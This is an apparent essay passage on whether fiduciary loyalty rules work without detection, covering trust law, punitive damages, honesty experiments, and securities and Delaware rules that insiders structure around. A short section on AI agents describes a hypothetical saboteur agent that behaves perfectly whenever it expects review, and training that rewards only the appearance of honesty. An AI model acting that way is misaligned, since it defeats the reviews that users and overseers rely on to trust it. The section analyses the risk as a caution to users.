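Evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. On eight measures of fraud or its likelihood, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies between 1998 and 2000. The two groups also did not differ significantly in frauds that emerged between 2004 and 2006, after the unusual scrutiny had faded. A gap would probably have appeared in that later period too if Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest, or if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway.

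The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since even determined auditors miss some fraud. If any fraud at the former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate was below 0.33. It was below 0.33, too, if the Enron scandal made people look harder at the other companies.

Other limits are harder to correct for. The researchers had only 21 auditor-revealed frauds. Every case was an allegation, because companies settle such claims before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. A restatement also need not involve fraud. The frauds were mostly misstatements to investors, which differ from a fiduciary's secret profit. A false revenue figure might be harder or easier to spot than a trustee's interest in a company that bought land, depending on how well the trustee has hidden that interest.

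The figure also covers only detection, the first part of p. If the figure is right and every detected case ended in full payment, a fiduciary who faces only disgorgement would keep two-thirds of his gain on average. If only half of the detected cases ended in full payment, p would be about 0.17, and he would have to pay six times what he took for liability to deter him.

Wrongdoing may be detected less often in private trusts than in large companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees, the media and industry regulators played a bigger part than investors, auditors and the SEC in exposing reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. A family trust may have no employees, no industry regulator and nothing to interest a newspaper.

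Beneficiaries are often poorly placed to detect a breach or sue over it. Kelly points out that many are children or people who cannot manage their own affairs, which may be why someone set up a trust for them. The person who created the trust may also have restricted what the trustee has to tell them. A beneficiary who discovers a breach may still not sue, because the trustee is a relative or has discretion over how much money she receives. She may also have to pay for her own lawyers, while the trustee charges his to the trust.

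Discovering misconduct does not always lead to payment, even when officials investigate. Kelly describes the Bishop Estate, a huge charitable trust that a Hawaiian princess's will established in 1884 to educate Hawaiian children. A newspaper exposé, an investigation by the state's attorney general and a federal tax audit revealed extensive mismanagement and abuse. Each trustee was taking about $1 million a year in fees, which the tax authorities thought far more than their work was worth. The attorney general prepared to sue them for nearly $200 million.

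The trustees lost their positions but returned no money. They settled the case with insurance that the Estate had paid for. Earlier, an employee who was also a state senator had charged $28,000 to the Estate's credit card in casinos and sex clubs and had to repay it. The trustees later gave him a bonus that covered both the repayment and the tax on the bonus. In the deterrence condition, the chance of discovery had reached 1, but the wrongdoers themselves paid almost nothing.

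### Can a heavier penalty make up for a low chance?

Langbein thought the strict rule too harsh on open dealings and too weak against secret ones. A trustee who takes money secretly expects to keep more from undetected breaches than he returns from detected ones.

Sitkoff's answer for such a trustee is punitive damages, and he sees American courts' growing willingness to award them as a move towards the right level of deterrence. In the land sale, with p at 0.3, punitive damages would be about £467,000 on top of the £200,000 gain.

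But courts do not calculate punitive damages this way. American courts that allow them against trustees generally reserve them for "egregious" breaches, such as malicious or fraudulent ones. On Kelly's reasoning, the award should depend on how hard the breach was to detect. If a trustee openly empties the trust's bank account and is sure to pay, ordinary remedies already remove his profit, however outrageous his conduct. A secret commission is much less shocking, but it might require a large multiplier because so few principals would find out about it.

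Some courts, including those of Delaware and Maryland, will not award punitive damages for breach of trust. The New South Wales Court of Appeal also refused them for breach of fiduciary duty in *Harris v Digital Pulse* (2003).

Punitive damages, where available, can bring back the inquiry into motive that a strict loyalty rule avoids. California requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan. Under such a test, the beneficiary in the land sale could recover the £200,000 without proving why the trustee acted, but she would have to prove his state of mind to get the extra £467,000. If beneficiaries could do so in only half of the cases they otherwise won, the extra award in those cases would have to double, to about £933,000, to have the same effect on average.

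This difficulty is smaller when a trustee has worked hard to hide his interest. A nominee shareholder and a false account of who owns the buyer are good evidence of dishonesty once someone finds them, as the false grant dates were at Maxim. Dishonesty is harder to prove when he has merely said nothing and can claim that he did not think his interest mattered.

Severe penalties may also burden honest fiduciaries. In *Matter of Rothko* (1977), New York's highest court made two executors with conflicts of interest pay for the later rise in value of Mark Rothko paintings they had sold from his estate. Wellman (1978), in *Punitive Surcharges Against Disloyal Fiduciaries*, objected that severe penalties are especially unsuitable for hidden conflicts, because the threat of them adds legal costs to honestly run estates. The deterrence condition instead implies that hidden conflicts call for larger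 penalties, because p is lowest for them. Wellman's objection is strongest for conflicts that a fiduciary might not know he has, since he might reasonably pay lawyers to check for them. It is much weaker for a trustee who sells land to his own company and conceals the fact. A court could limit the multiplier to deliberate concealment, though the beneficiary would then have to prove that the concealment was deliberate.

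Samuel Bray, an American scholar of legal remedies, considers the case for punitive damages against trustees "not proven". Kelly reports his argument that they would increase deterrence for cautious trustees, who need it least, and reduce it for reckless ones, who need it most. Kelly worries less about frightening trustees, because a trustee who finds the risk too great can resign. But the option to resign doesn't help a family that cannot find a willing trustee.

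American constitutional law also limits very large multipliers. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. In the land sale, a punitive award of nine times the £200,000 would bring the total to £2 million, enough to deter when p is 0.1 but not when it is 0.05. The court had accepted in an earlier case that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, but a multiplier of 20 or 50 would still be hard to defend.

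The trustee's own wealth sets a firmer limit. Suppose everything he owns, including his £200,000 gain, is worth £2 million. A court can order him to pay more than that, but he can't pay it. If p is below 0.1, the most he can expect to pay, on average, is therefore less than his gain. If p is 0.05, the payment needed to deter him is £4 million, but an award of that size would deter him no more than an award of £2 million.

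More generally, if W is everything the wrongdoer could be made to pay, no payment can deter him when p is below G/W. This limit matters most for people who have large opportunities for gain but little money. If the trustee owned nothing except the £200,000 he had taken, W would equal G, and he would be deterred only if enforcement were certain. He can also lower W by spending the money or moving it beyond the beneficiary's reach. Wealthy trust companies can be made to pay larger penalties, though even their wealth may be small compared with some of the losses they could cause.

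In practice, a court may take much less than everything a defendant has. Robins Kaplan notes that California courts need meaningful evidence of a defendant's finances before they can uphold punitive damages, a rule the state's Supreme Court set out in *Adams v. Murakami* (1991). The court reasoned that punitive damages should punish and deter defendants without ruining them. If judges would take no more than half of the trustee's £2 million, the probability of detection needed to deter would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

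Once p falls below the threshold, only a better chance of enforcement or a non-monetary penalty can restore deterrence. One way to raise p is to pay people to come forward. In their study of whistleblowers, Dyck and colleagues found that access to information and financial rewards both significantly affected how likely someone was to expose a fraud. In the land sale, a reward might persuade the nominee or an employee of the buying company to reveal who owned it. If that raised p from 0.05 to 0.2, the payment needed to deter the trustee would fall from £4 million, which is more than he has, to £1 million, which he can afford.

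## Do the rules restrain a fiduciary who does not expect to be caught?

Under the deterrence condition, a trustee who is sure that nobody will connect him to the buying company can be expected to sell it the trust's land. Some trustees would, but others would refuse. If a strict loyalty rule contributes at all to their refusal, such rules do not work only through detection and enforcement.

Directors of large American companies usually have liability insurance, and courts rarely order them to pay damages. Delaware, the legal home of many of these companies, also lets shareholders release directors from liability for carelessness. Yet Rock (1997), in *Saints and Sinners*, thought most managers served shareholders fairly well most of the time. He compared them to tenured law professors, who mostly try to teach well although they know nobody will dismiss them for teaching badly.

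There are at least three ways a loyalty rule could affect a fiduciary who does not expect to be caught. He may want to do right and learn from the rule what that involves. He may belong to a profession whose members have come to see following the rule as part of doing the job decently. Or following the rule may keep him out of situations where self-interest would bias his judgment without his noticing.

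### Guidance for a puzzled trustee

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why lawyers should not think at least as much about a "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is.

Fiduciaries are often puzzled because everyday ideas of loyalty don't settle many of the questions they face. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Fiduciary Loyalty Really Loyalty?* (2024) describes a study of large collections of text that found fiduciary loyalty largely distinct from ordinary kinds, such as patriotism or customer loyalty. Rock gives an example of how ordinary loyalty can mislead. When managers try to buy their own company and an outsider makes a rival bid, the other directors may feel they should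 stand by colleagues they have known for years, even though their legal duty is to shareholders most of them have never met.

The honest solicitor in *Boardman v Phipps* could have used the same kind of guidance. A solicitor who knows the no-profit rule knows that he must get informed consent before he profits, and he can do so without thinking about being sued.

Strict rules are particularly good at this because they depend on facts the fiduciary already has. The trustee in the land sale knows whether he owns the company that is buying, even if he is honestly unsure whether £1.0 million is a fair price in a weak market.

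But guidance only helps someone who was unsure. A trustee who sells land to himself for £200,000 less than it is worth, and uses a nominee to hide that he is the buyer, already knows that he is doing wrong.

### Judges as preachers

Rock himself thinks managers behave well because Delaware's judges teach them to. He calls the judges' opinions "corporate law sermons" and sees the judges more as preachers than as policemen. Their opinions tell long, detailed stories about directors who behaved well or badly, and company lawyers pass the lessons on to their clients. Rock estimated that there were only four or five thousand directors of large public companies, many of whom knew one another and cared what the others thought.

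Rock tested the idea on management buyouts, in which managers buy their company from its shareholders. The managers want a low price but have a duty to get the shareholders a high one, and they know more about the company than anyone else. About 400 buyouts of public companies, worth more than $160 billion, took place in the decade or so after 1979, although managers did not take part in all of them. Rock found only fifteen Delaware cases on management buyouts. In most of them, shareholders had asked the court to halt a deal. The judges nearly always refused, but they often criticised the directors severely. Rock thought this criticism shaped what later directors did, especially how independently they negotiated and whether they looked for other bidders.

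If he is right, fifteen cases influenced far more than fifteen deals, which a simple model of deterrence would not predict. But the judges could tell these stories only because someone had noticed the deals and sued, and nobody learns from a sale that stays secret. So a profession's norms may restrain a trustee whose own breach would never be discovered, but only if enough other people's breaches are discovered.

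Rock's account also applies less well to strict rules. Delaware judges were applying standards such as good faith, and he argues that standards work through stories because nobody can reduce them to a rule. Directors can learn less from the English cases on strict loyalty. A director who reads *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* learns that honest people had to give up their profits, which may teach him to be careful but doesn't show him how a bad director behaves.

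Rock himself accepts that a manager who stands to become very rich may stop caring what a judge says about him. He notes that during the 1980s the courts shifted their attention to the special committees of outside directors that negotiated with the managers. Committee members were not going to get rich from the deal, so criticism could still hurt them. For a thick-skinned dealmaker, Rock relies on the dealmaker's lawyer to warn him that a court might block the next deal, which is again ordinary deterrence. Rock also concedes that he had not established how, or even whether, the judges' lessons reached managers.

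Blair and Stout argue in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Behavioral Foundations of Corporate Law* (2001) that legal and market penalties control behaviour inside a company only imperfectly, and that people often cooperate because they have internalised trust and trustworthiness. Their evidence comes largely from experiments in which each player does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates. Many players cooperate even with strangers they will never meet again. How many do so depends on how much they give up by cooperating and on social cues, such as what the experimenter asks for and what players expect of each other. On this view, a judge who describes a director's role in moral language is giving such a cue.

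Penalties can sometimes do harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy. A trustee could likewise see disgorgement as a price he pays only if someone finds out. Leslie has a similar worry about removing the stigma from profiting out of a trust. But the day-care fine was tiny, and it would be rash to conclude from the study that heavy liability makes trustees less honest.

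How much a trustee must give up to stay loyal also matters to Blair and Stout's argument. If people cooperate less as the sacrifice grows, a professional norm will be weakest when a trustee could gain most by breaking it.

### Keeping the conflict away from the decision

In the House of Lords case *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell based the rule against conflicts on the danger that, "human nature being what it is", a fiduciary would be swayed by interest rather than duty. He denied that the rule rested on morality.

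The legal scholar Matthew Conaglen develops this idea into a full theory in *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010). A trustee selling land has some duties that are not unique to fiduciaries, such as taking proper care over the price. Conaglen argues that the loyalty rules exist to protect the performance of those duties, by keeping away influences that might lead the trustee to perform them badly. In the same way, a hospital bars an unwashed surgeon without asking whether he has an infection. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) similarly describes company directors' duties as "second-order obligations" that help ensure directors do the job they took on.

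Good experimental evidence supports the kind of influence Lord Herschell feared. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured man wanted $100,000. One person played the claimant and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, so both had a reason to be objective. Claimants' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than defendants' when they learned their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards. Negotiations failed for 28% of the pairs who learned their roles first and 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

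Everyone eventually had an interest in the outcome, but that interest distorted their view of the case much more if they had it while they were reading. A trustee who already owns the buying company when he studies the valuations may therefore come to believe sincerely that £1.0 million is generous. If he sells the company first, or leaves the decision to a co-trustee with no stake in it, whoever decides can weigh the evidence without that pressure.

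Of the three ways a rule might work without detection, this is the most persuasive for honest people, because they don't have to notice their own bias. The trustee only has to notice that he owns the company. But someone has to act on that fact, and if it is the trustee, he has to be willing to obey a rule when he would gain by breaking it. The protection also depends partly on courts. In Conaglen's theory, rescission and the account of profits help to remove temptation by denying the fiduciary his gain, but they can't do this for someone who expects to keep it.

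The result is different if someone else removes the conflict. A family that appoints a trustee with no interest in land companies is protected from this particular sale even if he is dishonest.

### How honest are people when nobody can check?

All three accounts assume that at least some people behave well without being watched. Economists have tested this assumption many times by asking participants to roll a die in private and report the number, paying them more for higher numbers. The experimenter cannot tell whether any particular person lied, but knows what the average would be if everyone told the truth.

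Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). The studies involved more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying.

Suppose each spot on the die pays $1. Honest reports would average $3.50 and always claiming a six would pay $6.00, so lying can add up to $2.50 per person on average. People in these studies would take about 60 cents of that. The average report hardly changed as the stakes rose from a few cents to around $50.

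Individuals differ widely from the average. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, who introduced the die design in *Lies in Disguise* (2013), estimated that 39% of their participants were completely honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. The rest lied a little, for instance by reporting a low roll as a fairly good one. A trustee like these might never sell the land to himself but might charge the trust for a few hours he didn't work.

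From the combined data and some new experiments, Abeler and his co-authors concluded that two motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest, best explained the results. The second motive can operate even when nobody can prove a lie, because a person who reports a six knows that the experimenter may suspect one.

*Incentives and Cheating* (2017), by Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy, tried to separate a dislike of lying from a fear of exposure. In the usual version of the experiment, participants reported a die roll, and raising the reward made little difference to how much they lied. In another version, they first thought of a number and then reported whether the die had matched it, so even a hidden camera could not have exposed a lie. People lied more in this version, and more still when the reward was larger. Some of the honesty in the ordinary die experiments may therefore come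 from worry about exposure, which makes it weaker evidence against the view that rules need detection.

The experiments have other limits. No participant stood to gain £200,000, and none took steps to hide anything. They also had no principal who trusted them, and such trust might have made them more honest. The experiments tested honesty in general, not obedience to a fiduciary rule. Still, fear of punishment alone would be hard put to explain why participants passed up three-quarters of the money they could have gained dishonestly.

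Professional norms are harder to test. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants received the money only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Beforehand, half answered questions about their work at the bank and the others about everyday matters such as watching television.

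Bankers who had been thinking about everyday life reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% that chance would produce. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, equivalent to misreporting about 16% of losing tosses. Students and employees in other industries showed no similar effect. The researchers concluded that the bank's business culture weakened its employees' honesty.

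Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo could not repeat the result. In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), they report that reminding 768 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region of their work did not significantly increase dishonesty. Cohn and his co-authors replied that many banks had refused to take part, and that banks with a poor culture might be the most likely to refuse. This is a fair point, but the original finding also came from a single bank that had agreed to take part. The safest reading is that workplace norms may differ a good deal between firms. If they do, a profession can teach its members to bend a loyalty rule as well as to keep it. Even the bankers who had been thinking about their jobs gave up most of what they could have gained by lying.

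### When the agent may only look loyal

These findings show that the "only" in the report's question is too strong for human fiduciaries, because many people will follow a rule when nobody can check, and a clear rule helps them do it. But each of the three mechanisms works only on someone already partly disposed to comply. A puzzled trustee has to want to know what the rule requires, a professional has to care what his colleagues think of him or what he thinks of himself, and a trustee with a conflict has to be willing to step aside.

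Brooks (2018), in *Loyalty and Agency in Economic Theory*, distinguishes structural loyalty, which incentives and safeguards produce in people who pursue only their own interests, from loyalty of character, which some people have or acquire. He also describes a third kind, in which people keep to a commitment or a rule of conduct even against their own interests. Adam Smith was thinking about structure when he wrote about the East India Company's clerks, who traded on their own account thousands of miles from their employers. Smith blamed the clerks' situation rather than the clerks themselves, and thought it completely foolish to expect clerks "quite out of sight" to give up a fortune because of a simple order.

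A principal who cannot rely on structure has to be able to recognise good character. Brooks discusses the economist George Akerlof's explanation of how this can work. Parents and elite schools teach honesty partly because employers reward people who seem honest, and the easiest way to seem honest is usually to be honest. The explanation depends on honesty being hard to fake. A family choosing a trustee can look back over decades of small occasions when he could have cheated and apparently didn't, and few people would keep up an act for so long.

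Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that outward behaviour may not be enough for loyalty, which in law as in life depends partly on how a person deliberates and whether that deliberation guides what he does. A saboteur can behave exactly as a loyal person would while he waits for a chance to do damage. A commitment that lasts only until a better offer arrives isn't loyalty either. They describe the view that a fiduciary's duties consist solely of the no-conflict and no-profit rules as "fiduciary loyalty for the bad man", because under it he need only avoid a clear list of things, whatever his reasons.

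One of their examples is *Item Software v Fassihi*. Fassihi, a director of a small software distributor, urged his colleague to bargain hard with the company's main supplier. This may have been good advice, and someone who heard only the advice would have had no reason to doubt him. But he was secretly asking the same supplier to end the relationship and give the business to a company of his own. In 2004 the English Court of Appeal held that his duty of loyalty had required him to tell the company about his own misconduct. Such a duty may well lead a director who regrets doing something foolish to confess, but for a director like Fassihi, who was hiding a plan, it mattered only after the plan had come out.

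Galoob and Leib's account therefore sets a higher standard of loyalty than the strict rules do, but it gives a principal no way to see whether a fiduciary meets it. If they are right about what loyalty is, much of it is even harder to see than who owns a company.

The difficulty is greatest when an agent's dispositions are unknown, as is usually the case with an AI agent. Its provider's training may make it behave well. A system that reliably follows instructions might keep a strict loyalty rule better than most people, since it can apply the rule every time and has no financial needs of its own. But nobody can yet confirm by inspecting a system that its training worked, and the die experiments don't help, because their participants were people, most of whom had grown up being told not to lie. Training can also directly reward the appearance of honesty, in which case Akerlof's reason for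 trusting appearances no longer holds.

A clean record is weak evidence of loyalty if a disloyal agent could tell when it was being reviewed. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be loyal or to be a saboteur that behaves perfectly whenever it expects a review. The user reviews 1,000 of its purchases and finds nothing wrong. Both kinds of agent would have produced this record, so the odds are still even. If the saboteur instead misjudged when it was under review and gave itself away in 1% of the reviewed purchases, its chance of getting through all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000, and the clean record would be strong evidence of loyalty. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can tell when someone is checking them.

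The risk of cheating also changes when many users rely on the same AI agent. If 1,000 families each appoint a different trustee and 20% of trustees would cheat when unobserved, about 200 families will lose money. If the families all use copies of one AI agent, the copies will probably share the same disposition, so a 20% chance that the agent would cheat means a 20% chance that almost every family loses money. The expected number of victims is the same, but users can no longer count on most agents being decent.

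A user in this position should not rely on the agent's conscience when deciding how much power to give it. Guidance and professional norms may still influence the people who design and sell the agent, much as the Delaware courts turned to committee members when the managers stopped listening. The protective idea behind the no-conflict rule survives best, provided that someone other than the agent applies it. A user can choose a shopping agent from a provider that owns no suppliers and takes no commissions, so the provider's interest cannot bias the agent's choices. This would not remove any aims the agent had picked up in training without the user's or provider's knowledge.

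## Can an agent obey a bright-line rule and still be disloyal?

An agent who cannot hide a transaction may still be able to change its form. Structuring means arranging conduct to fall outside a rule's wording while achieving what the rule's makers wanted to prevent. Every record can be accurate, and the agent can truthfully say that he kept the rule.

Whether structuring works depends partly on how the law defines what it forbids. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule takes lawmakers more work to write, but people can then learn more easily what they may do, and courts can decide cases more easily. Rules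 fit imperfectly, though, since a speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones.

A bright-line rule depends on easily identified facts, such as a date or the identity of a buyer. This lets an honest fiduciary know whether he is complying, but it helps an evasive one just as much, because he knows before he acts exactly which fact to avoid. Under a standard, he would have to guess how a court would judge the whole arrangement.

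The no-conflict rule is strict but not really a bright line, because many arrangements can bring personal interest and duty into conflict. Legislators and regulators often choose narrower triggers. A narrower trigger makes a breach easier to prove, but it also makes the rule easier to plan around.

### Two trustees and two bargains

Suppose Adams and Brown are trustees for different families, and each trust holds land worth £1.2 million. In March, Adams sells his trust's land to Brown for £1.0 million. In May, Brown sells his trust's land to Adams for the same price. Each man has gained £200,000 and each trust has lost £200,000, as if each man had bought the land from his own trust at that price.

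A rule that bars a trustee from buying trust property, himself or through a company he owns, does not cover either sale. Adams and Brown did not need a nominee, and they did not lie about who the buyer was.

The wider no-conflict rule covers the sales if Adams sold cheaply because he expected Brown to return the favour. That expectation gave him a personal interest in a low price. His beneficiary could have the sale cancelled without proving that the price was unfair, since Brown knew about the conflict, but she would first have to prove that the two sales were linked.

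Her trust's records show only the first sale. The second is in another family's records, which she has no right to inspect. Even if a land registry reveals the second sale, two trustees who know each other might have traded honestly in a weak market. She would look for signs of a bargain, such as identical discounts, a short gap between the sales, or a failure to advertise either property. There may be no messages to find, because Brown could have understood what Adams wanted without being told.

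A third trustee makes the link harder to see. Adams's trust sells to Brown, Brown's trust sells to Clark, and Clark's trust sells to Adams. No two trustees have sold to each other, so an investigator who compares pairs of trustees will find nothing.

Lawmakers could forbid two trustees to buy from each other's trusts within a two-year period. The ban would catch Adams and Brown, but it would miss the ring of three and any pair who waited 25 months. It would also stop some honest sales. Without such a ban, the beneficiary has to prove what Adams expected in return, although the strict rule was meant to spare her from having to prove a trustee's state of mind.

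### Six months and a day

Section 16(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets a bright-line loyalty rule for a company's directors, its officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of its shares. If they buy and sell the company's shares within less than six months, in either order, they must hand any profit to the company. Congress wanted to stop insiders from exploiting confidential information, but the claimant doesn't have to show that the insider had any.

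Section 16(b) is easy to enforce because insiders have to report their trades publicly, and a shareholder can sue for the company if its directors won't. It is also harsh, because courts match the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price, so an insider who lost money overall may still owe a "profit". Yet an insider with a real secret can escape the rule by waiting six months before he sells. He would then face only the general ban on insider trading, under which the claimant has to prove what he knew.

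Emerson Electric, an American manufacturer, used the other threshold. In June 1967 it bought 13.2% of Dodge Manufacturing at $63 a share in a hostile bid. Dodge's shareholders then approved a merger with another company, and Emerson decided to sell. In August it sold just enough shares, at $68, to bring its holding down to 9.96%. Two weeks later it sold the rest at $69.

The statute covers a large shareholder only if it owned more than 10% both when it bought and when it sold. Emerson Electric split a sale into two batches to avoid liability. In *Reliance Electric v. Emerson Electric* (1972), the US Supreme Court still let it keep the profit on the second batch, about $690,000. Emerson had to hand over only the profit on the first, about $185,000.

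A year later, the court decided a harder case, *Kern County Land Co. v. Occidental Petroleum*. Occidental had also bought more than 10% of a company, Kern County Land, in a hostile bid. Kern County Land defended itself by agreeing to a merger with Tenneco that would convert Occidental's shares into Tenneco shares. Occidental didn't want to be a minority shareholder in Tenneco, so it granted Tenneco an option to buy the new shares, which Tenneco could not exercise until six months and a day after Occidental's bid had closed. Occidental made about $19.5 million.

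The claimant argued that Occidental had sold its shares within the six months, either when it granted the option or when the merger converted the shares. The court disagreed by six votes to three. It treated these as unorthodox transactions and asked whether they could have been used to abuse inside information. It thought they could not, because Kern's managers were fighting Occidental and were unlikely to share secrets with it, and because Occidental could not stop the merger. Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the majority had replaced Congress's objective rule with the case-by-case inquiry that Congress had wanted to avoid.

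In *Reliance*, a literal reading protected a deliberate plan to avoid the rule. In *Kern County*, the court considered the rule's purpose and excused a bidder who had probably committed no abuse, but doing so required it to examine the facts of a takeover battle. Interpreting a bright-line rule by its purpose can therefore narrow the rule as well as broaden it.

Insiders could also use options to get around the rule. An insider who expects good news can buy a call option (an option to buy shares) instead of the shares. If the price rises from $20 to $30, he gains much as he would have from the shares. Courts had not generally treated buying an option as buying the shares, so he could buy the option and sell shares he already owned without making a purchase that the rule would match with the sale. The SEC adopted a general solution only in 1991, 57 years after the rule was enacted, when it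 began treating the purchase of a call option as a purchase of the underlying shares.

Some investors have since bought securities that they can convert into shares, under a contract that stops them from holding more than, say, 4.9% of the company at once. They can convert some, sell the shares, and then convert more. In *Levy v. Southbrook* (2001), a federal appeals court held that such a cap kept an investor below the 10% threshold, even though the investor might eventually convert into far more shares than that.

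### Trading plans that began too soon

The SEC created a different kind of bright line in 2000. Executives receive much of their pay in shares and nearly always know something the market doesn't, so an honest executive may find it hard to sell without risking a charge of insider trading. Rule 10b5-1 gave executives a defence if they had set up a trading plan before they learned the inside information. The plan had to fix the amounts, prices and dates of the trades, or a formula for them.

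The rule required no delay between adopting a plan and trading under it. An executive who suspected that a bad quarter was coming could adopt a plan on Monday and sell on Tuesday. He could also adopt a plan to sell and cancel it if he learned good news, because insider trading law punishes trades and a cancelled sale is not a trade.

Alan Jagolinzer, an accounting researcher, found signs of both tactics in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009). Executives tended to sell under the plans after the share price had risen and before it fell, and to end sales plans early when their companies were about to do well.

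*Gaming the System* (2021), by David Larcker, Bradford Lynch and colleagues, examined more than 20,000 trading plans that executives used between 2016 and 2020. About 14% of the plans produced a sale within 30 days of adoption and 39% within 60 days. Nearly half covered a single trade. The paper identified three warning signs: a short delay before the first trade, a plan with only one trade, and a sale in the quarter the plan was adopted, before the company announced that quarter's results. Sales with these features tended to come before a fall in the share price relative to other companies in the industry. The pattern faded when executives waited longer before selling.

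Executives may sell after a good run, when prices are more likely to fall back, but that would apply to slow plans as well as quick ones, so it does not easily explain the difference the delay made. The figures cannot show which executives had inside information, because each could point to a valid plan.

The SEC rewrote the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now usually wait at least 90 days before trading, and sometimes up to 120, depending on when the company publishes its results. They can generally use only one single-trade plan a year and cannot run overlapping plans. When they adopt a plan, they must certify that they have no inside information. Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or end a plan. In addition to these detailed requirements, the SEC added a standard that requires insiders to act in good faith throughout the life of the plan.

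A prosecution under the old rule shows what a standard can add. Terren Peizer was executive chairman of Ontrak, a healthcare company. In August 2021 he adopted a plan to sell shares about an hour after Ontrak's chief negotiator confirmed that the company's largest customer would probably end its contract. He began selling the next trading day. Six days after he adopted the plan, Ontrak announced that it had lost the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44%. In June 2024 a jury convicted him of securities fraud and insider trading.

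Peizer had satisfied the mechanical parts of the rule, but the defence was not available to someone who already had inside information. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what he knew and when. They could do so because other people had told him about the customer. The case would have been much harder to prove against an executive who had drawn his own conclusions from a few weak sales figures.

### Delaware's safe harbours

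In March 2025 Delaware created new safe harbours for conflicted transactions. A safe harbour protects people from liability if they follow a set procedure. The dispute over these protections reached the Delaware Supreme Court in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026).

The most important provisions concern controlling stockholders, who have enough power over a company to direct it. A controlling stockholder who sells the company an asset benefits from a high price and can influence the directors who agree to pay it. Delaware's Supreme Court said in 1983 that "there is no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware," and the state's courts traditionally made the stockholder prove that both the price and the process were fair.

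The court later let a controller avoid this fairness review if he obtained approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other stockholders in an informed vote. It required both because his influence might compromise either one. The court first set out this route for buyouts in 2014, and in 2024 it confirmed that both approvals were also necessary to avoid the review in other conflicted deals.

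The 2025 statute, SB 21, displaced the 2024 decision. Either approval now protects the deal, except when a controller takes a company private. The committee must have at least two directors, and the board must have found each of them to be disinterested. They must know the material facts and have the power to reject the deal. A majority of the disinterested members must then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.

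Suppose a controller sells his company a power plant worth $90 million for $100 million. The committee knows everything relevant and bargains in good faith, but not very well. Under the earlier law, without a stockholder vote, the controller risked a trial on whether $100 million was fair. Under SB 21, a court that finds the committee's approval valid cannot order him to pay anything, even if it thinks the price was too high.

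The statute also gives planners a voting threshold they can stay below. Delaware courts used to decide whether someone with less than half the votes controlled a company by looking at the power he actually had. Under SB 21, such a person must have at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent in effect to majority control, unless he has a right to choose most of the board. A founder who dominates a company with 32% of the votes is outside the definition, much as Emerson was at 9.96%. The founder still owes duties if he is a director or officer, but not as a controlling stockholder.

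Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the new law. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset related to a wind project in Idaho. A committee of directors whom the board considered independent had approved the deal at $107 million, and it closed at $117 million. The other stockholders did not vote on it. Rutledge argued that the safe harbours unconstitutionally reduced the powers of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's fiduciary cases. He also objected that the law applied to deals made before it was enacted.

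In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Stockholders could still bring their claims in the Court of Chancery, which would decide whether a deal met the conditions for protection. The legislature had changed the law that the court applied, but not the court's power to hear the case. On the second argument, the justices doubted that Rutledge had lost a vested right, and held that the legislature had acted for a permissible purpose in any event. They did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid, so that claim continues. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) reports that the company intends to defend against it vigorously.

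Supporters of the change argued that judges could rarely dismiss a fairness case early, so even a fair deal might lead to years of expensive litigation. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state, points to fears that companies would leave Delaware and take their incorporation fees with them. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*, the law firm Paul, Weiss welcomes the certainty and "clear roadmap for deal parties" that the change provides.

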